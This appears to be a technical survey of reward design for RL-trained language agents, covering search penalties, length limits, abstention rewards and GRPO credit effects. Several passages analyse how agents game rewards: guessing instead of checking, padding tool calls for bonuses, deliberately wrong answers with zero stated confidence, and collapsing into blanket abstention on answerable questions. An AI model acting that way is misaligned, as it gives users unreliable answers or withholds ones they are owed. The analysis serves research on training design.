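| Strategy | Questions looked up | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
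| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model, reasoning on, with corrected odds | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

According to the first two rows, an agent that decided using only its average accuracy should look things up whenever γ is above 0.391, and would get a reward of about 0.26. The reasoning model did better than that without any help, so its decisions must have depended partly on which questions it could answer correctly. The corrected odds added another 0.010 to its reward and made the agent respond more strongly to γ, with more lookups when delay reduced the reward only slightly and fewer when the reduction was large.

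Ding and colleagues did not train the agent itself on PopQA. They suspect that a model given long RL on such questions would learn particular facts before it learned to correct its confidence, but they report no RL result for this task.

The researchers ran RL on the file-reading task, where the odds of each formatting option are estimated from the file's name. A name containing "tsv", for example, makes tabs the likely separator. A small separate model learned to predict each feature of the format from the name and was right 67% of the time. That was close to the best possible accuracy, because the researchers had drawn the formats at random and the most likely option had an average probability of about 67%.

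Each test multiplied the reward by a factor d between 0.5 and 1, and each run of the code multiplied it by a factor between d^0.5 and d^4, equivalent to between half a test and four tests. The best first move depends on how much a run reduces the reward compared with a test. Suppose that only one feature is in doubt, the likeliest option has a 67% chance of being right, and a failed run reveals the right one. With d = 0.9, if a run reduces the reward as much as two tests, running the code first is better, with an expected reward of 0.76 compared with 0.73 for testing first. If a run reduces it as much as four tests, testing first is slightly better, with an expected reward of 0.59 compared with 0.58.

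At every cost ratio, the model trained with ordinary RL tested before its first run. The untrained model did too, but it ran more tests.

| Agent | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with odds | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| RL | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| RL, with odds | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

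The untrained model's habit probably explains this. As in the key-and-hammer puzzles, RL couldn't reinforce a move that the model never tried. When the prompt included the odds, the untrained model sometimes ran code first, so RL could compare attempts that did with attempts that didn't.

Adding the odds to RL raised the reward by 0.022 when the penalty for a run was half that for a test, and by 0.012 when the two penalties were equal. It made no significant difference when the penalty for a run was two or four times that for a test. In those cases, RL's fixed policy of testing first did little harm.

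Another fixed strategy, always running code first in the likeliest format, did almost as well as the adaptive agent, RL with odds. The two were statistically indistinguishable at three of the four ratios of run penalty to test penalty. The fixed strategy fell clearly behind only where a run was penalized as much as four tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing the odds, and less from weighing them against the discount each time.

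Wrong odds can also be worse than none. RL without odds achieved an average reward of 0.259. The average was 0.251 when the researchers corrupted 40% of the predictions, and the same when they gave every option equal odds. Odds that put 95% on a wrong option lowered it to 0.203. Ding and colleagues describe the decline as gradual, which is fair, but a designer should still check the estimator on fresh tasks before passing its output to an agent.

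### Haste without a speed bonus

The rewards described so far fall with every search, but agents can also become hasty when the reward has no term for time. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained web-search agents on questions made from chains of clues. Such a question might ask for a footballer who was born in the same town as a certain novelist and later managed a club founded in a certain year. In the baseline runs, a correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.

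The number of tool calls fell at first, rose slightly, and then kept falling. The agents increasingly settled on an answer that fitted the last few clues and didn't check the others. This table shows accuracy averaged over four benchmarks. The "rubric" agents received an additional reward for evidence, explained below.

| Agent | 4B model, 64,000 tokens | 4B model, 128,000 tokens | 30B model, 64,000 tokens | 30B model, 128,000 tokens |
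|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| RL on the final answer | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| RL with rubric reward | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) on the final answer improved the agents' scores at 64,000 tokens, the limit used in training. At twice that limit, both models scored slightly worse than they had before RL. Doubling the limit raised the larger model's score by 8.3 points before RL but by only 1.4 points afterward. The models had learned to search in a way that suited the training limit, and they made little use of the extra tokens.

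The length limit itself encouraged early answers. An attempt that exceeded it earned 0, even if the agent was close to a correct answer. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a candidate, and further checks would make it 95% sure but carry a 10% risk of exceeding the limit. The expected reward is 0.90 for answering at once and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for checking first. Answering at once is better whenever the risk is above 5.3%. The limit therefore acts as a deadline and creates an early-commitment premium that a designer would miss by reading only the reward formula.

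Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) report a more extreme case in *LEXIHORIZON*. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter search agent with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Under the shorter limit, many attempts ran out of tokens, and the agent then began to write much shorter responses and use tools far less. It produced a valid answer in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under the longer limit, and its accuracy on one benchmark was 22.8%, compared with 59.8%. The agent earned a small bonus for each tool call under both limits, so the bonus was not enough to counteract the effect of the shorter one.

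Rewards for format can have a similar effect. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *QuarkMedSearch* that when format earned its own reward, models for medical search learned to force out an answer before they ran out of room, even a wrong one. Adding a speed score to an accuracy score carries the same danger, as described earlier. The researchers changed the reward to 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for anything else. The trained agent scored 55.7% on 140 medical questions, up from 40.7% for the model it was built on, but new data and supervised training contributed to that gain. Under the new reward, a wrong answer and no answer both earn 0, so the agent loses nothing by guessing unless the designer also rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly.

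Rewarding only the final answer can also produce too much searching. In a *SAAS* experiment, agents trained this way had almost stopped answering from memory by step 50. Later in training, about half of their searches came after they had collected enough evidence. Most questions in that experiment needed only a search or two, and searching usually helped. Zhang and colleagues' agents worked much closer to their length limit, where one more search could ruin the attempt. When only accuracy is rewarded, the amount of searching depends on details like these.

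### Penalties, bonuses and rewards for evidence

The most direct way to stop needless searches is to penalize every search equally. *SAAS* reports that training with this penalty collapsed at around step 250, as the agent gave up searches it needed. One problem is that the need for search changes during training. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

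Their alternative first tests whether a question needs a search. The model attempts the question repeatedly, both with and without search. If at least two of the attempts without search succeed, every search incurs a penalty α. If all of them fail but some attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt. Unclear cases and wrong answers incur no penalty. The penalty starts only after a first stage of training on accuracy alone.

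With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method answered 45.8% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks and used 1.13 searches per question. The most accurate rival system answered 43.6% correctly with 1.89 searches. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method was slightly less accurate than the same rival (48.7% against 49.8%) but used less than half as many searches (0.97 against 2.19). When the researchers applied the penalty from the start of training rather than later, the smaller model ran only 0.18 fewer searches per question, but its accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

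*LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also penalizes excess searches only when the answer is correct. Searches are excess if they go beyond the fewest that have led to a correct answer to that question so far in training. A fully correct answer with k excess searches earns 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.75k), which is 1 with no excess searches, 0.74 with one and 0.61 with two.

This schedule is steep. Suppose an agent has already used the minimum number of searches and is 70% sure of its answer, and one more search would make it 90% sure. If a wrong answer gets no reward, the expected reward is 0.70 for answering now and 0.66 for searching again. To maximize its reward, the agent should skip a search that would raise its chance of being right by 20 points. Penalizing only correct answers protects an agent that would fail anyway, but the penalty can still be too large.

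The minimum can also reflect luck. If an agent once guessed correctly after a single search, every careful attempt at the same question looks wasteful. The *SAAS* method reduces this problem by recalculating the minimum from current attempts, although a lucky attempt can still set it. Hindsight caused a similar problem for the time-series triggers.

In one set of runs, Lan and colleagues tested their penalty with and without other help, which consisted of written advice and an example of a successful search. A language model produced the advice by comparing good and bad attempts. The last column shows the score that a language-model judge gave the answers on one benchmark.

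| Training prompts | Search penalty | Searches per question | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 2.16 | 63.1 |
| Plain | Yes | 1.03 | 58.1 |
| With advice and example | No | 2.06 | 65.3 |
| With advice and example | Yes | 1.62 | 64.2 |

With plain prompts, the penalty halved the number of searches but lowered the score by 5.0 points. When the prompts included advice and an example, it removed about a fifth of the searches and lowered the score by only 1.1 points. Across four benchmarks, the complete system searched 39.6% less than ReSearch, a leading system, at similar accuracy. The penalty alone probably wouldn't have cut searches that much while keeping accuracy similar.

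A designer who thinks an agent searches too little can reward it for searching more. Nong and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 0.9 for quality, then add 0.5% of that score for each tool call, up to 30 calls. A fully correct answer receives 0.90 without tools and 1.035 after 30 calls, before a cap on the total reward. The bonus also applies to partly correct answers, but not to completely wrong ones.

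The bonus is small, so accuracy still matters more than effort, but it does reward useless searches. An agent that is already certain of its answer gains by making all 30 calls, unless they have more than a 13% chance of ruining the attempt. The trained agent was more accurate than the model it started from on all three benchmarks, and the largest gain was from 51.1% to 59.8%. But Nong and colleagues report no run without the bonus, so its contribution to these gains is unknown.

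The agent keeps its own reasoning but sees only its five most recent tool results in full, which leaves room for more evidence. Before this restriction was added, old search results piled up and the agent made 29.5 tool calls on average. The restriction raised that average to 54.9 and improved accuracy on every benchmark. Both versions had the same bonus, so the difference came from how the agent used its context. When an agent stops too soon, clearing old results from its context may work better than rewarding it for continuing.

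The rubric reward from Zhang and colleagues rewards evidence instead of effort. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts. A fact counts as supported only if the agent's final response names the people or things it involves, a page the agent cites backs it up, and a chain of other supported facts links it to the answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns 0.7 + 0.3r, where r is the attempt's share of supported facts divided by the highest share in its group of attempts. For example, if an attempt supports four facts out of ten and the best attempt supports eight, a correct answer earns 0.85.

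Under this reward, tool calls rose after the initial fall, and accuracy improved on all four benchmarks, as the earlier table shows. The agents also supported their answers better, though far from completely. On questions that every agent had solved, the larger model connected 5.2 of about 10 facts to its answer, compared with 4.5 before RL and 4.0 after RL that rewarded only the final answer.

Small changes to the design removed much of the gain. With the smaller model and the longer limit, average accuracy was 36.6%. It fell to 32.4% when the evidence share of the reward was 0.5 instead of 0.3. Accuracy was 31.9% when facts no longer had to connect to the answer, because the agent collected true but irrelevant facts. When wrong answers could also earn credit for evidence, accuracy was 27.1%, lower than with no evidence reward. The method also requires questions that break down into a list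 of checkable facts, which many open-ended questions don't.

The next table applies each reward to two kinds of search, assuming that wrong answers earn nothing and that neither search risks exceeding a limit. The first kind of search would raise the agent's chance of being right from 70% to 90%, and the second cannot change the agent's answer.

| Reward | What a correct answer earns | Search that raises the chance to 90% | Search that cannot change the answer |
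|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | worthwhile | makes no difference |
| Discount for each search (Ding and colleagues) | 1, multiplied by γ per search | worthwhile if γ is above 0.778 | not worthwhile |
| Penalty for needless searches (*SAAS*) | 1 − α per excess search | worthwhile if α is below 0.222, or if the search isn't excess | not worthwhile if it is excess |
| Decaying reward for restraint (Lan and colleagues) | 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.75k) | not worthwhile if it is the first excess search | not worthwhile if it is excess |
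| Capped search bonus (Nong and colleagues) | 0.9, plus 0.5% per call up to 30 | worthwhile | worthwhile until the 30th call |
| Rubric reward (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7 + 0.3r | worthwhile | worthwhile if it supports another fact |

Only the rubric reward distinguishes between two searches when neither changes the answer. This distinction is useful when a reader needs to verify the answer, but wasteful when only the answer matters.

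### When fewer searches accompany better answers

A drop in the number of searches does not by itself show that an agent is answering too early. *KARL* trained its company-document agent on the outcome of each task. On 87 questions, the agent's average number of searches fell from 91 before RL to 52 after one round and 32 after two, while its accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%.

Most of the searches that training eliminated had been useless. Before training, the agent often found every document it needed and then kept searching. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, it ran an average of 134 more searches after finding the last of those documents. Two rounds of training reduced this to 56.5. Its queries also became more varied. On one benchmark, it found 37% more distinct documents than the untrained model over the same number of searches.

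However, the 87 questions were a favourable sample, because the researchers chose only questions for which all three versions of the agent had found every necessary document. This isolates the searches made after the evidence was complete. The results therefore show that the agent learned to stop when it had enough evidence, but they can't show how often it stopped too early.

On one difficult question, the trained agent found the answer at step 155, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps and the untrained model used all 200 without success. But on another question, which had five conditions, the trained agent answered after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another, both times without confirming the last condition. The untrained model had used all its allotted steps trying to confirm all five.

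Training also increased the share of attempts in which the agent gave up early. In one attempt, the agent retrieved the figures it needed to answer a question about sports statistics, but kept looking for a page with the total instead of adding them up. It stopped after 13 queries without answering. The *KARL* researchers suspect that the agent had learned a false association between short searches and correct answers. Such an association could easily arise, because easy questions take fewer searches and agents get more of them right. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, correct answers took about 10% fewer searches than wrong ones on average.

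## Setting the reward for abstaining

Several of the search agents above lost nothing by guessing, because a wrong answer earned the same reward as no answer. The gap a designer sets between these two rewards determines how sure an agent should be before it answers. This threshold is easy to calculate, but trained agents often don't follow it.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. An agent that is right with probability p earns p − L(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer when p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is the break-even confidence, and answering only above it is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. L should be the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Mohamadi,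 Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where answering then requires 99% confidence.

If abstaining earns a instead of 0, the break-even confidence is (L + a)/(1 + L). Multiplying all three rewards by the same number doesn't change it, but an early bonus that multiplies only the reward for correct answers by w lowers it to (L + a)/(w + L). With L = 1 and a = 0, doubling that reward lowers the break-even confidence from 0.5 to 0.33, so a bonus meant to speed up answers also lowers the standard of evidence for them.

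The next table compares other ways to reward an early answer. In each case, the normal penalty is 1 and abstaining normally earns 0.

| Early reward | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.50 |
| A correct answer earns 1.5 | 0.40 |
| A correct answer earns 2 | 0.33 |
| A correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one loses 2 | 0.50 |
| Any answer earns an extra 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Any answer or abstention earns an extra 0.5 | 0.50 |

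A discount on correct answers alone has the opposite effect. With γ = 0.9, a correct answer after five steps earns 0.59, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If γ also discounts the penalty, the threshold stays at 0.5.

The break-even confidence applies only to the choice between answering and abstaining. Whether to gather more evidence first depends on the value of information. In the comma example with a penalty of 3, abstaining beat guessing, and testing beat both. Raising the reward for an early correct answer above 1.29 makes guessing better than abstaining, and raising it above 2.14 makes guessing better than testing too.

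### Rewards with three values

Stating the penalty in a prompt doesn't make a model follow this arithmetic. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading 2025 models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 per question.

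Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the three values in training instead. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-valued reward that gave abstentions −1 as well. Suppose a model tries a question twice, abstaining once and answering wrongly once. Under the two-valued reward, both attempts earn −1, so GRPO makes neither more likely. The three-valued reward puts the abstention above the group's average, so GRPO makes abstaining more likely.

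The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that received relevant documents with each factual question.

| Training | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
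| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Here the agents changed in the direction the formula predicts. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. About 63% of the lost answers were therefore correct, which fits a threshold that moved from 0.5 to 0.75, although the figures come from separately trained models.

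Wei and colleagues recommend an abstention reward of 0. But they scored the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the objective that a reward of 0 trains for. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 per 100 questions, compared with −1.6 for the model trained with a reward of 0.

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the abstention reward at 0 and varied the penalty for wrong answers. They trained a small model on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5 to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95% of the harder ones. On difficult mathematics problems, a larger model's error rate fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 2.75% with a penalty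 of 10, while its abstention rate rose from almost zero to 34.4%.

The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle and so earned 0. This was a failure of training, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle under a penalty of 20. The model trained at 10 nearly failed in the same way. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10%.

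### An adaptive reward with the same threshold

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed abstention reward treats every question as equally difficult. They estimate p from the share of correct answers in each GRPO group and derive a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining. This reward is 1 when every answer is wrong, 0 when half are right and −1 when all are right.

An adaptive reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining is larger for harder questions, but it has the same break-even confidence as a fixed reward of 0. With a penalty of 1, answering is worth 2p − 1, so abstaining is better under either reward when p is below 0.5. The adaptive reward only doubles the margin. At p = 0.2, abstaining beats answering by 0.6 under the fixed reward and by 1.2 under the adaptive one. Pan and colleagues derive 1 − 2p by subtracting the gain that abstaining gives up from the loss it avoids. That is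 already the whole difference between abstaining for 0 and answering, so using it as the reward for abstaining counts the difference twice.

A wider margin could still help a model learn faster. When Pan and colleagues put 1 − 2p directly into the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points, because the higher group average on hard questions left less credit for the rare correct answers. TIAR therefore calculates GRPO's credits from the fixed rewards, then adds 1 − 2p to the credit for abstentions only. This version scored better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets for how well the model chose when to abstain, with almost the same accuracy. Those figures come from one training run of 20 steps, so the advantage is uncertain. *UCPO* (2026) also calculates the credit for abstentions separately, because a group with many correct answers can have such a high average that GRPO discourages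 justified doubt.

### The abstention trap

A small change in the abstention reward can have a large effect because of how GRPO, in its usual form, calculates credit. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model tries a question five times, gives four wrong answers and abstains once. If abstaining earns 0 and an error −1, the abstention gets a credit of 2.0 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If abstaining earns −0.9, the credits are the same, because the division cancels the smaller gap between the rewards. The preference for abstaining disappears only when abstaining also earns −1.

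Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *KARL*, a paper on false answers that is unrelated to the document-search agent of the same name discussed earlier. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong every time it doesn't abstain. Among the groups of attempts that affect how often it abstains, the most common are those containing only errors and abstentions. Early training therefore pushes the model almost entirely towards abstaining, before it has learned to answer the questions it is capable of answering. If it starts to abstain in every attempt, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. They call this the "abstention trap". In one run with a three-valued reward and 64 questions per training batch, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

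Their alternative reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Abstaining earns −1 if any attempt in the group is correct, and 1 if none is. The first stage of training uses this reward on half of the questions. On the other half, it rewards only correct answers, so groups without a correct answer have no effect on training. The second stage uses the alternative reward on every question.

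The new reward also changes the break-even confidence. Abstaining earns a reward only if every other attempt fails. If there are eight attempts and the other seven all answer, the break-even confidence is about 0.20, because at that level the chance that the agent's answer is right is about equal to the chance that the other seven are all wrong. The break-even confidence rises as more of the other attempts abstain. Some of the method's extra correct answers may therefore come from answering at lower confidence, which also produces more errors. The table gives results on questions that people typed into a search engine.

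| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

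Gao and colleagues rank their method first for both models, using a reliability score that gives more weight to correct answers as abstentions increase. With a penalty of 1 for errors (last column), their method does better than the plain three-valued reward for Llama but worse for Qwen. For Llama, the plain reward is better once the penalty exceeds 1.5. A model that knows few of the answers may be right to abstain 83% of the time, even if that rate looks excessive.

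Training can also remove abstention. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers throughout the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back because the model never abstained in any attempt, so there was nothing to reward, as with the hammer in the key-and-hammer puzzles. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on open-ended mathematics questions. The untrained model abstained on 0.03% of questions, and after RL with an abstention reward of −0.25 it never abstained.

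They tried to fix this by first training the model on examples in which "I don't know" had replaced a random 30% of the answers. Random examples like these teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but not when to say it. With an abstention reward of −0.5, the agent abstained on 39% of questions and got only 35% right and 26% wrong. The agent that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, which is a far better result when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

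### How reward can rise while the agent stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain a second cause of collapse, which doesn't depend on GRPO. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5, the break-even confidence is 0.82. Answering everything earns −1.475 per question on average, answering only the easy half earns 0.225, and abstaining on everything earns 0.

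At first the agent answers nearly everything and loses heavily, so training makes answering less likely. The agent uses many of the same internal features to decide whether to answer each question, so it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. As answers become rarer, training is less able to reverse this change, because the reward's effect on the probability of answering, P, is proportional to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001.

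Many training programs use a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving away from its original behaviour. If the original model answered freely, the penalty should pull the collapsed model back towards answering. Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this pull contains the same factor, P(1 − P), so it shrinks along with the effect of the reward. The agent then almost always abstains for a very long time. Meanwhile, its average reward has risen from −1.475 towards 0, so the designer sees steady improvement on the chart.

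They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to begin each response with a marker for either answering or refusing. On 500 questions that the model could nearly always answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The losses on hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering by step 10. It started again only after more than 6,000 steps, in a single run.

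GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another distortion when answers are rare. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a credit of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. If the one answer is correct instead, it gets +2.65. Training therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1, and encourages answers at any confidence above 50%. An answer at 60% confidence becomes more likely, even though it loses 1.2 on average under the intended penalty of 4.5.

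The collapse can happen only if answering everything loses reward on average, the questions share the features that control answering, and the agent can choose to abstain. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided it because its training data may not have met the first condition. That explanation may be incomplete. Without documents to consult, the Qwen model in the TruthRL experiments got only 35.3% of the same test questions right even after two-valued training, so answering everything would have lost reward at a penalty of 1. Yet the version trained with three values answered about a third of the questions, getting 24.9% of the full set right and 8.7% wrong. Meeting the conditions makes collapse possible, but a designer has to track the share of questions answered to know whether it is happening.

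The proposed repair takes abstaining out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, a separate program withholds any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L). Every attempt now produces a score that depends on the answer, so the learning signal doesn't vanish.

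The weight α on correct answers has to be above 1. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and reports it honestly. It earns an average of 0.76 from the confidence term alone. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported zero confidence, it would earn 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

In three runs with the smaller model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small added component, so they did not test confidence that a model states in words. They also built the training data to make collapse possible, and did not test refusals that can appear anywhere in a response.

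### When the abstention reward gives little control

An abrupt change in how often an agent abstains can be reasonable. Jha and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions and tested each on about 100 of them.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
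| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A model that cannot predict which questions it will get right should switch from answering everything to answering nothing when the threshold passes its average accuracy. Granite's jump came at about that point, while Qwen changed more gradually.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a jump in abstention that is harder to justify. They trained a separate model at each of several abstention rewards, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. At an abstention reward of −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share answered dropped abruptly on all three sets of questions, although the break-even confidence at that reward is only 0.05. Raising the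 reward further had little consistent effect, as these results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model show.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Search questions answered | Obscure facts answered | Trivia answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Part of the first drop may have been justified, because a model could easily have less than a 5% chance of being right on many obscure facts. But the agents also abstained on questions that were worth answering. Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of the model for accuracy alone and ranked its answers by estimated confidence. The agent trained at −0.5 answered 19.5% of the questions on obscure facts. After setting aside the same share of the copy's answers, starting with the most confident, the copy was right on about 39%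 of the next 17% of questions, well above that agent's break-even confidence of 25%.

The division in GRPO would explain the jump. These runs used five attempts per question, as in the earlier example, so raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 would have been enough to give a single abstention among four errors its full credit of 2.0. The division explains the flat part less well. If a group has one correct answer, three errors and one abstention, GRPO discourages the abstention when the reward for abstaining is −0.9 and encourages it when the reward is 0, so the size of the reward should still matter for questions like that.

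Zhang and colleagues recommend training for accuracy and choosing the confidence threshold for answering afterwards, similar to the fix Che and colleagues propose. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that an answer is right. A designer can then change the share of questions answered without retraining. At the same share of questions answered, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and was better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It did best with a reasoning model and was slightly worse, on average, with the other two. Training with TruthRL improved the model's answers as well as teaching it to abstain, and the strongest confidence estimates identified the untrained model's wrong answers just as well as TruthRL did.

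Some evidence favours keeping abstention inside the model. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, whenever errors on the mathematics problems carried a penalty, a model given their three-valued training scored higher than one trained to state its confidence. But they had to train a new model each time they wanted to change the standard for abstaining. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly.

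### Abstaining partway through reasoning

A model that reasons at length can also abstain before it reaches an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate at every token how likely the model's final answer is to be right, given what it has written so far. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns r. They stop the model when the estimate falls below r. Setting r = L/(1 + L) requires the same confidence to answer as a penalty of L for errors with 0 for abstaining, so r = 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

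The estimate comes from a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and was trained on complete solutions marked right or wrong. Without abstaining, Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the program let it finish only the most promising 10%, it got 64% of those right. Methods that decided whether to abstain before the reasoning began, or at one fixed early point, reached at most 34%. At that abstention rate, the program also saved more than 90% as much computing as abstaining before the first token would have.

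However, the model shouldn't always stop when its chance of success is low. Suppose r is 0.5 and the current chance is 0.4, so under the rule the model abstains and receives 0.5. Suppose also that another page of reasoning has a 40% chance of finding a promising method, which would raise the chance of success to 0.9. Otherwise the chance falls to about 0.07, and the model can abstain then and still receive 0.5. The expected reward for continuing is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The rule makes the model stop too soon because it compares abstaining now only with continuing to the end, and leaves out the option of abstaining later.

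Davidov and colleagues include this loss in their comparison with methods that check once at a fixed point. They prove that their rule earns at least as much as such a method minus the "recovery surplus", which is the average gain from attempts that the rule would stop early but that recover by the fixed point. In the example, the surplus is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16, the same amount the agent loses by stopping. If weak attempts never recover, the surplus is zero and stopping early loses nothing.

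They also prove that the rule is optimal when the underlying model is optimal, but this has little bearing on the example. If a question has a fixed correct answer, an optimal model in their set-up reaches it with certainty whenever it can, so further reasoning reveals nothing about its chances of answering correctly.

The objective includes no penalty for each token, so by Good's theorem an ideal reasoner would lose nothing by finishing its reasoning before deciding. The reason to stop partway is to save computation, and a designer who wants to weigh that saving has to set a penalty for computation. In the example, the extra page is worth writing if its penalty is less than 0.16.

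### Combining an early bonus with an abstention reward

None of these experiments varies an early bonus and an abstention reward together, so there is no direct evidence on how a trained agent responds to both. Wei, Jha, Zhang and their colleagues changed the reward for abstaining but gave no extra reward for speed. Ding and colleagues varied the discount for gathering evidence but did not penalize wrong answers.

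In the formula for break-even confidence, a higher reward for abstaining early can offset a higher reward for early correct answers. With a penalty of 1, doubling the reward for early correct answers lowers the break-even confidence from 0.5 to 0.33, and raising the early abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 brings it back to 0.5. But this doesn't restore the incentive to gather evidence. In the comma example, guessing was worth 0.40 and testing first 0.80. With both changes, guessing is worth 1.10 and testing first is still worth 0.80, so the agent should skip the test. If the designer instead doubles the penalty for early errors along with the reward, the break-even confidence also stays at 0.5, but guessing is worth 0.80, the same as testing first.

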